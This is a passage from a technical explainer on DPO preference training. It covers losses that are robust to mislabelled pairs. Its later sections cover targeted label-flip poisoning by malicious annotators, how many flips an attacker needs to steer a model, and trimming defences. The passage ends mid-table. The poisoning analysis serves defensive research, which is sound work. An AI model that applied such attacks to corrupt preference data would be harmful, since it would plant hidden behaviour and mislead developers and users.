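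The vectors also transferred unevenly to new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues computed them from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, while tweet style became stronger. A vector that passes its tests on one kind of prompt may therefore need new tests, and probably a new α, for another kind.

Real users usually have more than one preference, so the researchers also combined vectors. The table shows three of the methods they tried for steering two traits at once. The change is relative to steering for one trait alone, and both measures range from 0 to 100. Subbiah and colleagues treated a coherence score below 75 as a sign of partly incoherent text.

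| Model | Method | Change in trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | A different layer for each vector | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | A different layer for each vector | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

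Every method weakened the traits, and the methods that preserved them better tended to make the text less coherent. With four traits at once, most methods produced text that no longer expressed the preferences at all. Poor tuning may explain part of this loss, since the researchers kept the strength of the averaged vectors fixed as they added traits. But an engineer who wanted to serve many users this way would have to retune the strength for each combination of preferences.

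## Changing the DPO loss to resist wrong labels

Engineers with varied preference data have a good reason to keep DPO, because it can teach a model different preferences for different kinds of prompt and a single steering vector can't. Menon and colleagues' theorem on uneven flip rates is another reason to keep it.

DPO is vulnerable to wrong labels because the per-example weight σ(−m) approaches 1 on them once the model has learned the right answer. The loss determines this weight, and replacing the loss means editing a line or two of code.

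### Two corrections that use the flip rate

Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). Flipping a label changes the pair's margin from m to −m. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for a probability ε that each label is wrong by mixing the losses for both possible labels:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

The slope of ℓ(m) is −σ(−m), so the slope of the mixture is −(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m). Because σ(m) = 1 − σ(−m), this equals −(σ(−m) − ε), and the pair's weight is σ(−m) − ε. With ε = 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.39 and is negative beyond it, so a model can still memorize a wrong label, but only with about 80% confidence.

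Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) minimizes

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε),

and the same calculation gives a weight of σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). Suppose the correct label has margin m. The dataset contains that label with probability 1 − ε and the flipped one with probability ε. When we average the rDPO loss over the two cases, the terms in ℓ(−m) cancel and the remaining factor is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε) = 1. The expected loss is therefore exactly the DPO loss on the correct label.

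The table compares these weights with that of Hölder-DPO, a later method that multiplies the DPO weight by σ(m)^γ. The table uses ε = 0.2 and γ = 2.

| Loss | Weight | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − ε | 0.793 | 0.300 | −0.193 |
| rDPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.327 | 0.833 | 0.340 |
| Hölder-DPO | σ(m)^γ σ(−m) | 0.00004 | 0.125 | 0.007 |

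rDPO gives a wrong label at m = −5 more gradient weight than DPO does, while Hölder-DPO gives it almost none. rDPO compensates by also giving correct labels more weight. For example, five pairs might share one direction, four with correct labels and margins of 5, and one with a flipped label and a margin of −5. Under rDPO, the correct pairs have a combined weight of 1.360, and the flipped pair has a weight of 1.327 in the opposite direction. The difference, 0.033, is the total weight DPO would give the five pairs if all their labels were correct. Under DPO, the flipped pair outweighs the four correct pairs by 0.97.

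Patrini and colleagues split the logistic loss so that the labels affect only one term, −m/2. Random flips multiply this term by 1 − 2ε on average. rDPO reverses this by multiplying the term by 1/(1 − 2ε), much as raising α restores a shortened steering vector. cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2ε again, which shrinks it further. With one flipped label among the five pairs, DPO's confidence settles at 80% and cDPO's at 68%, while rDPO's keeps growing as it would with five correct labels.

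rDPO doesn't prevent memorization, because its cancellation requires the gradients of flipped and correct pairs to lie along the same direction. A model that can fit each pair separately can keep lowering the rDPO loss by raising every margin, including those of wrongly labelled pairs, since the weight on each pair's gradient never falls below 0.333.

### What rDPO guarantees

For a model with d adjustable weights on fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training on n pairs gives an error of order

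(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, the same factor as for a mean difference. This holds only if the flips are random, the engineer knows ε, and the starting model's responses vary along every feature. For neural networks, the bound contains an extra term that more data doesn't remove. The researchers suggest choosing ε by cross-validation in practice.

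rDPO was tested by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

Later experiments were less favourable to rDPO. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave rDPO the true flip rate, but its win rates stayed within half a point of DPO's on two datasets, at flip rates from 0 to 40%. A likely reason is that they trained for only one epoch, and the choice of loss matters only after the margins have spread out. While margins are near zero, rDPO gives every pair a weight of about 0.83 instead of 0.5, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale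 the gradient, which largely cancels this effect.

### Redescending influence

Masahiro Fujisawa, Masaki Adachi and Michael Osborne introduced Hölder-DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* to limit the influence of wrong labels without knowing ε. DPO can be understood as fitting the model's preference probabilities to the data by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is very sensitive to data the model considers unlikely. Hölder-DPO uses a less sensitive divergence, which gives the loss

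γσ(m)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)σ(m)^γ,

where γ > 0 sets how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels.

No pair's weight in DPO can exceed 1, so an outlier's influence levels off, as it does in a median. Statisticians call an estimator "redescending" if a point's influence rises at first and then falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. With γ = 2, the weight σ(m)²σ(−m) behaves this way. It peaks at a margin of about m = 0.69, and at m = −5 it is about 3,000 times smaller than at its peak.

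The method assumes "tail contamination", meaning that a nearly correct model assigns flipped labels very low probability. Formally, the average of σ(m)^γ over the flipped pairs must be close to zero. This is reasonable for blatant mistakes, but less so when one response is only slightly better. If a correct model gives the better response a 60% chance of winning, the flipped label still has σ(m) = 0.4 and σ(m)² = 0.16. Real mistakes probably cluster on such pairs. The model also has to become nearly correct first, and at the start of training every pair has the same weight.

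The implemented loss doesn't quite match this theory. It replaces an integral over all possible data with an average over the training pairs to make one term computable. Differentiating this loss gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)², which has an extra factor of σ(−m).

With γ = 2, the default, this weight is the same at m and −m, so a correct label and its flipped copy produce gradients of equal size. The loss values at m and −m always add to −1, so the loss is symmetric, like the unhinged loss. This symmetry doesn't depend on the tail assumption, and it may explain the method's robustness to random flips better than the redescending property.

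### Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also avoids estimating ε. The paper reports that lowering β can compensate for a starting model trained on poor text, but doesn't restore DPO's performance when 40% of the labels are flipped. Dr. DPO therefore changes how the pairs combine, replacing the average loss with

−β′ log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ).

Each pair's weight is then σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m), divided by the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the dataset. With β′ = 0.5, the numerator is the same as the weight in Hölder-DPO's theory with γ = 2. With β′ = 2, the numerator is about 0.08 at m = −5, so a wrong label keeps much more influence than with β′ = 0.5.

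Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the methods that are not redescending. Their proof is doubtful because it divides by an average over only the flipped pairs, which shrinks along with the numerator. The actual loss averages over all pairs, and the correct ones keep that average well above zero, so a badly mislabelled pair's weight should fall to zero in Dr. DPO as well.

### Symmetric losses for preferences

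Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses directly in a method they call SymPO. Instead of the unhinged loss, they prefer two losses that give up convexity:

- The sigmoid loss is σ(−m), which gives each pair a weight of σ(m)σ(−m).
- The ramp loss gives each pair a weight of 1/2 while its margin is between −1 and 1, and no weight outside that range.

Both losses give almost no weight to a pair whose margin is very negative. This could keep a badly wrong model from improving, but in preference training every margin starts at zero, so no pair begins with a negligible weight.

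The researchers first trained networks for 100 epochs to judge which of two handwritten digits is larger. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained for one epoch on 20,000 pairs. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, GPT-4o mini preferred the sigmoid-trained model's answers to the reference answers in 60.7% of comparisons, against 55.5% for DPO. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 82.1% and 79.6%. But without added flips, the sigmoid loss was also ahead, by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on HH-RLHF, so only about half of each advantage is clearly due to robustness to the added noise.

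With unlimited data, symmetric losses are guaranteed to learn a reward that ranks responses correctly despite random flips, but the reward doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The paper also proves that errors which depend on a response's position are equivalent to random flips. Its example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, but the result doesn't cover that case, because those errors all favour GPT-4's style, which a model can learn from the text. If the annotator never chooses GPT-3.5, the labels contain no evidence of when its answers are better.

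### Honest minorities and wrong majorities

A loss that gives less weight to unlikely labels also gives less weight to unusual opinions. Suppose 70% of people prefer a gold necklace as a gift and 30% prefer silver, and all the labels are honest. DPO's confidence in gold settles at 70%, matching the population. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 or a sigmoid loss, the majority outweighs the minority at every step, and confidence keeps rising towards 100%. The model still ranks gold above silver, as the guarantee for symmetric losses implies, but it no longer reflects the 30% who prefer silver.

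Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and the minority's as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language but inappropriate for forming opinions or deliberation, where they recommend distributionally robust methods. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes such methods, which train a model to perform well under a range of possible preferences instead of only the mix in the training data.

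Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits well. Despite the name, this is nearly the opposite of preparing for the worst case, which generally means giving more weight to pairs that the model fits badly. Those badly fitted pairs could be honest minority views or mistakes, and an engineer can't tell which from the margin alone.

The problem is worse when most of the labels are wrong. In the earlier example of 150 pairs about medical advice, an adversary flipped 100 labels. If all 150 pairs share one direction, DPO settles on the wrong advice with 67% confidence. A sigmoid loss, or Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, keeps raising that confidence towards 100%, because the 50 correct labels look like outliers.

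In Hölder-DPO's theory, the correct labels could still outweigh the wrong ones if the model had already learned from other pairs to give the right advice a probability above two thirds. The implemented loss doesn't have this protection at γ = 2, because it gives a label the same weight whether the label matches or contradicts the model's prediction. A larger γ would give more weight to labels that match what the model has already learned.

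### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues also began with film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. The researchers discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, leaving 10,000 clean training pairs. They then flipped 10 to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every flip rate, and it kept improving after the other methods had levelled off early in training.

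At 40% flips, it scored 0.942 with γ = 2. rDPO scored lower here but reached 0.99 in a very similar experiment by its own developers, perhaps because the training settings differed. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable within a study than across studies, though even within a study, a new method tends to score best in the paper that introduces it.

The second test used HH-Golden with up to 40% of labels flipped. Hölder-DPO again had the highest win rates with two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. With Phi-2, it was the only method to beat GPT-4's answers in more than half of comparisons. HH-Golden is an easy case for the tail assumption, because a model soon learns to recognize GPT-4's responses and then assigns flipped labels a very low probability.

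The third dataset, OASST1, is more varied, with 18,000 messages in 35 languages. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels and trained two larger models, updating only small matrices added to each model. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| rDPO | 0.574 | 0.599 |
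| Dr. DPO | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.631 | 0.647 |

Dr. DPO achieved about half of Hölder-DPO's improvement on Ministral-8B and 40% of it on NeMo-12B, as one might expect if both methods discount unlikely labels. The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, so small differences in win rate may not be meaningful.

### Estimating the flip rate and deleting suspected pairs

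A model trained with Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. Write pᵢ for σ(mᵢ), the probability that the trained model gives to the label of pair i. The estimated flip rate is

1 − (average of pᵢ) × (average of pᵢ^γ) / (average of pᵢ^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label a probability of 0, the two averages of powers are equal and the formula gives the true flip rate. The method then flags that share of the dataset, starting with the lowest-probability labels.

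On the film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and too low beyond that. The table shows results for a true rate of 40%. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.25 | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 89% | 69% |
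| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 79% | 86% |

With γ = 2, deleting the flagged pairs would leave about 24% of the remaining labels wrong. With γ = 6, it would leave about 10% wrong and discard more correct pairs. But an engineer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell from the estimates which γ is best.

On the original HH-RLHF data with Phi-2, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. This matches the figure researchers usually quote, but the match is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the method gave almost the same estimate on film reviews when the true rate was 40%. The rate in HH-RLHF could therefore be considerably higher than 25%.

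Ambiguous pairs can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose every label is right, and the model gives half of them a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.5 because the two responses in those pairs are equally good. With γ = 2, the formula still gives a flip rate of about 16%.

In many of the flagged HH-RLHF pairs, the model should have refused the request, but both responses gave information. One of these pairs came from a conversation about snorting cocaine. Yeh and colleagues also found such pairs. Deleting them may be sensible, but they aren't label flips, and reversing their labels wouldn't help.

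Deleting the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method that Fujisawa and colleagues tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. An engineer might therefore use a robust loss to find suspicious pairs and then train the final model with ordinary DPO. This requires two training runs and could remove honest minority views from the data.

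### Flips that depend on the pair

Random-flip corrections use one ε for the whole dataset. FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, estimates a separate flip probability εᵢ for each pair. A logistic regression computes it from the responses' length, predictability and implicit rewards under the model in training. The loss for the pair is

−log[ (1 − εᵢ)σ(m) + εᵢσ(−m) ],

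which is the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing that label, allowing for a possible flip. The pair's weight is the DPO weight multiplied by

(1 − 2εᵢ)σ(m) / [ (1 − 2εᵢ)σ(m) + εᵢ ].

If εᵢ = 0, this factor is 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. If εᵢ = 0.2, a label at m = −5 has a weight of about 0.02. At εᵢ = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above that it is negative, so training pushes the model towards the response labelled as rejected. FA-DPO can therefore correct a group of pairs in which most labels are wrong, if the regression gives those pairs an εᵢ above 0.5.

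Xu and colleagues prove that with the right flip probabilities and unlimited data, the loss has the same best model as DPO on clean labels. In practice, they train the language model briefly, use it to fit the regression, and then update the model and the regression in turn. Omitting the initial fitting lowered ranking accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% in one configuration on HH-Golden with 20% flips.

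The table shows results on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate compares its answers with those of the starting model.

| Model | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, rDPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
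| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

These are by far the largest gains from any of the modified losses, but the test suited the method. The researchers scored each pair with another logistic regression on the same kinds of features, and flipped the label if the score exceeded a threshold. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. The flips still followed a simple rule that FA-DPO could partly learn, and human mistakes are unlikely to be so regular.

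The results without added flips are a better guide to real errors. On the original UltraFeedback data, FA-DPO raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, about the same as DPO's 67.0%.

A pattern in the labels can also have more than one explanation. If annotators reject the more detailed response only when both responses are long, they may be getting tired, or they may really prefer less detail in long answers. FA-DPO could reverse those labels in either case. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask the annotators or have careful readers relabel a sample of the long pairs.

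## Targeted label flips and the removal of high-impact pairs

Each modified DPO loss needs the wrong labels to have some convenient property, such as being random or following a pattern the method can learn. An adversary can choose flips without any such property.

Annotators are well placed to make targeted label flips because they decide the labels, though they can't change the texts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious annotator as arguably the most realistic threat to preference data.

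### How one flip changes the gradient

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study label flips in a simplified form of DPO that uses a log-linear model. The model gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a fixed feature vector and training adjusts only the weights θ.

If d is the difference vector ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) and θ₀ holds the starting weights, the pair's margin is m = βd·(θ − θ₀) and the gradient of its loss is

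−βσ(−m)d.

Flipping the label turns d into −d and m into −m, so the gradient becomes βσ(m)d. The change is

βσ(m)d + βσ(−m)d = βd,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. The weights θ have dropped out, so a flip changes the pair's gradient by the same vector throughout training. At a margin of 0, the pair's weight goes from 0.5 in the right direction to 0.5 in the wrong one. At a margin of 3, it goes from 0.05 to 0.95. The total change is 1 in both cases.

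Patrini and colleagues' way of splitting the logistic loss implies that each flip adds m to the total loss. In log-linear DPO, m is linear in θ, so a set of flips affects training only through the sum of its difference vectors, and an attack works by shifting an average.

### How many flips an attacker needs

An attacker who wants training to end at particular weights must flip enough labels to cancel the clean-data gradient at those weights. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so no difference vector is longer than 2 and each flip changes the summed gradient by at most 2β. If the clean-data gradient, summed over all pairs, has length G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. For a fixed target, G grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset requires more flips but not necessarily a larger share of the labels.

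How much a set of flips can achieve also depends on whether their difference vectors point the same way. If no flip changes the gradient by more than B and no two changes have a cosine similarity above c, then K flips together change it by at most

B√(K + cK(K − 1)).

With B = 1 and 100 flips, this limit is 10 if the directions are unrelated and 100 if they are identical. Yang and colleagues measured similarities in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. The highest similarity was 0.81 in a random set of 401 pairs and 0.26 in a set of the same size chosen for variety, so the limits are about 90 and 52. An attack is impossible if G exceeds the limit. But c is the highest similarity between any two pairs, so one near-duplicate can make a dataset look more vulnerable than it is.

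In a small test on SHP, flipping 7 of 50 labels (14%) left the trained model about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. The researchers had built that target from seven flips, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could reach whatever harmful policy they chose.

Kusaka and colleagues derived bounds on the smallest number of flips that would make a reward model give the scores an attacker chose. If the model has n fixed features, the N labels affect it only through n sums. When N is much larger than n, many sets of flips of different sizes have the same effect. In simulated data, the attack could be done with fewer flips once there were about five pairs per feature. In this setting, adding features never reduces the number of flips needed and usually increases it.

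They then took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same intended effect. This time they trained whole language models with DPO. The table orders the results by the number of pairs per feature, calculated from the dataset and model sizes.

| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
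| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% |

The attacker's savings in label flips rise steadily with the ratio of training pairs to features, as the theory predicts. A third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features, showed no savings. Collecting more pairs for the same model can therefore lower the share of labels that an attacker has to control.

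The largest reduction cut the share of flipped labels from 5% to about 3.5%, which is still more than 5,000 flips in HH-RLHF. Part of this reduction came from a weaker attack, since the original flips made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer on average and the smaller set made them only 27% longer. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features exactly and can adjust the probability of each label continuously. When training changes the features too, the minimum number of flips could in principle be much lower, but training might then produce a different model from the one the attacker wanted.

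### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on the constant change βd. Its length shows how much damage a flip of that pair could do, and anyone who has the texts can compute it before training. The defender chooses a number K that should be at least as large as the number of flipped labels. Trim-K then works as follows:

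1. Compute the score s = β‖d‖ for every pair.
2. Sort the pairs by score.
3. Delete the K pairs with the highest scores.
4. Train with ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs.

The score uses only the length of d, which a flip leaves unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which pairs the defence deletes. Trim-K removes the pairs where a flip would matter most, without trying to identify which labels have been flipped.

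Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring pairs less weight. The pair with rank r, counting from the highest score, has weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and weight 1 otherwise. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway to the cutoff has 0.30, and pairs scoring just above the cutoff have almost full weight. A smaller τ makes the method more like Trim-K, and a larger one makes it more like ordinary DPO.

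### What the theorem guarantees

Trimming leaves two sources of error. Deleting honest pairs changes what the model learns even if nobody has attacked the data, and any flipped pairs that survive still pull it in the wrong direction. Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … for the sorted scores and S for the sum of the top K. Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

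(S + K·s₍K+1₎)/N + K·s₍K+1₎/(N − K).

The fraction over N limits the bias from discarding honest data, and the fraction over N − K limits the harm from surviving flips. The bound holds for any K flips, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

In the earlier 100-pair example, flipping the 20 pairs with a projection of 3 lowered the mean from 1.0 to −0.2. With K = 20, Trim-K deletes those pairs and leaves the 80 short ones, whose mean is 0.5. An attacker who expects this would flip 20 short pairs instead. Trim-K would then delete the 20 honest long pairs, leaving a mean of 0.25. The mean stays positive but is three quarters smaller than the original, and two thirds of that loss comes from deleting the honest pairs.

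The theorem doesn't show that trimming helps. Ordinary DPO discards nothing, so K flips can change its average gradient by at most S/N. The bound for Trim-K is S/N plus further positive terms, so it is always larger. In the example with β = 1, the bounds are 0.825 for Trim-K and 0.6 for ordinary DPO, although Trim-K has the smaller true worst-case error at the start of training (0.375, compared with 0.6). A tighter version of the bound uses the true bias from discarding data, but computing that requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rank methods, so the evidence for trimming has to come from experiments.

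They also convert the gradient bound into a limit on how far the trained weights can move, provided that training stays within a bounded region. This limit is the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. In their main experiment, which has 384 features and β = 1, that curvature can't exceed 1/384. A gradient error of only 0.01 would allow the weights to be off by 3.8 and the model's divergence from the clean one to reach 7.4, several times more than any divergence they measured.

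The Trim-K bound grows at a reasonable rate, roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels when that share is small. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best possible guarantees for related problems with linear features are also proportional to the corrupted share, so some harm from targeted corruption seems unavoidable. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proves a nearly proportional guarantee for data that covers all behaviours well. With weaker coverage, its bound grows as the fourth root of the corrupted share, which is already 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupted.

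### Results with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from SHP. A small frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, so training adjusted only 384 weights. They flipped 48,000 labels, which they call a severe stress test, and set K to 48,000.

In 35,256 pairs, both responses had the same features, probably because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens and a long prompt left no room for the response. Flipping those labels has no effect. An attacker who avoided them would reverse 38% of the remaining labels.

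To measure the damage, the researchers listed 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choices of a model trained on clean labels and those of the model under test. A low value means the tested model stayed close to the clean one, but it doesn't measure whether its answers are good.

Some versions add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving away from the starting weights. The "highest-impact" attack flips the 48,000 pairs with the longest difference vectors. The targeted attack is designed to make training move the weights in the opposite direction from clean training. For the column without flips, the researchers set both K and rDPO's flip rate to zero.

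| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
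| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Against the highest-impact flips, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This is the ideal case for Trim-K, because it deleted every flipped pair and no others. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Trim-K had the same divergence when the researchers ran it on clean labels with K = 48,000, whereas Soft-Trim-K had only 0.007 on clean labels.

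The targeted attack was much harder to stop. The 48,000 longest pairs included only 42% of the flipped ones, so Trim-K kept 27,768 flipped pairs and discarded as many honest ones. This reduced the share of wrong labels only from 30% to 25%, and it removed many of the honest pairs that most strongly counteracted the attack. Without the penalty, trimming gave a worse result than ordinary DPO.

The penalty provided most of the protection, reducing DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.1176 (a 9% improvement), and adding Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.1232 (5%). To check whether the ranking mattered, the researchers also deleted the same number of pairs at random, which gave about 0.127. Choosing the longest pairs therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of Trim-K's small improvement.

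rDPO had the best result on random flips and the worst on the targeted attack. Its correction for a flip rate of 30% multiplies the labels' part of the loss by 2.5, even when an adversary has turned the average in the wrong direction. Dr. DPO failed almost as badly, probably because it gives more weight to labels that the model already fits, and by then the model was fitting the attacker's labels.

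WDPO and KLDPO, two distributionally robust versions of DPO, had nearly the same divergence in every column and the lowest divergence under the targeted attack. However, a model that had never trained would also score the same in every column. WDPO penalizes distance from the starting weights, so its consistency may partly mean that it learned little from any of the labels.

### Smaller attacks and a wrong K

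Because an attacker who controls 30% of the labels is an extreme case, Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with 5 to 30% of labels flipped, using 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the results for HH-RLHF. They measured divergence over only two responses per prompt, so these numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
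|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack on all three datasets. On SHP and UltraFeedback, divergence was about twice as high with the penalty as without it. The attack was weak at this size, cancelling only about 30% of the gradient it needed to cancel. With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty clearly helped on all three. Adding trimming to the penalty made almost no difference on HH-RLHF and helped only a little on the others, for example lowering divergence on SHP from 0.043 to 0.039.

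The defender also has to choose K without knowing the number of flips. If K is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too large, the method needlessly discards uncorrupted data. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels and varied K from 0 to 32% of the dataset. With the penalty, both versions of trimming beat ordinary DPO at every setting. Without it, trimming usually made results worse, and the best K was often zero.

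They also tried to choose K by comparing models with the clean one on held-out prompts. Only 15 of the 36 values chosen this way were large enough to cover the attack. A real defender couldn't use this procedure, because it requires a model trained on clean labels. A company could instead set K from its records, for example by counting the labels supplied by annotators it doesn't fully trust, but those labels may make up a large share of the dataset.

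### What trimming removes

The pairs with the longest difference vectors may also be the most informative. If one response answers the question and the other is nonsense, their features probably differ a lot, and the label is probably right. Trimming tends to keep the pairs that are hard to judge, where honest mistakes are probably more common. In safety data, the difference between a refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request could easily be among the longest, so Trim-K might delete many of the pairs that teach a model to refuse.

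Trimming also does little against an attack on a narrow subject. In the earlier example, an adversary flipped the labels of 100 of the 150 pairs about medical advice in a dataset of 10,000. If those pairs have ordinary lengths, Trim-K with K = 100 deletes the 100 longest pairs in the dataset, and on average only one or two of these concern medicine. About two thirds of the remaining medical labels are wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the change in the average gradient, because 100 flips among 10,000 pairs change that average very little.

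### Beyond log-linear models

When DPO trains a whole language model, a flip still adds m to the loss and changes the pair's gradient by exactly βg, where g is the pair's difference vector in parameter space. But g changes as the model trains, so a pair that looks harmless at the start can become influential later. The curvature argument also fails because the loss is no longer convex. In a reward model with fixed features and a linear output, a flip changes the gradient by the same constant as in log-linear DPO, but its effect on the final language model depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

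Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a small neural network on top of frozen features, with eight hidden units and fewer than 300 weights. They trained it on 6,000 SHP pairs in which a targeted attack had flipped 30% of the labels, and averaged the results over three runs. They scored the pairs once before training in one version, and recomputed the scores every 500 steps in another.

| Method | Scored once | Scores recomputed |
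|---|---|---|
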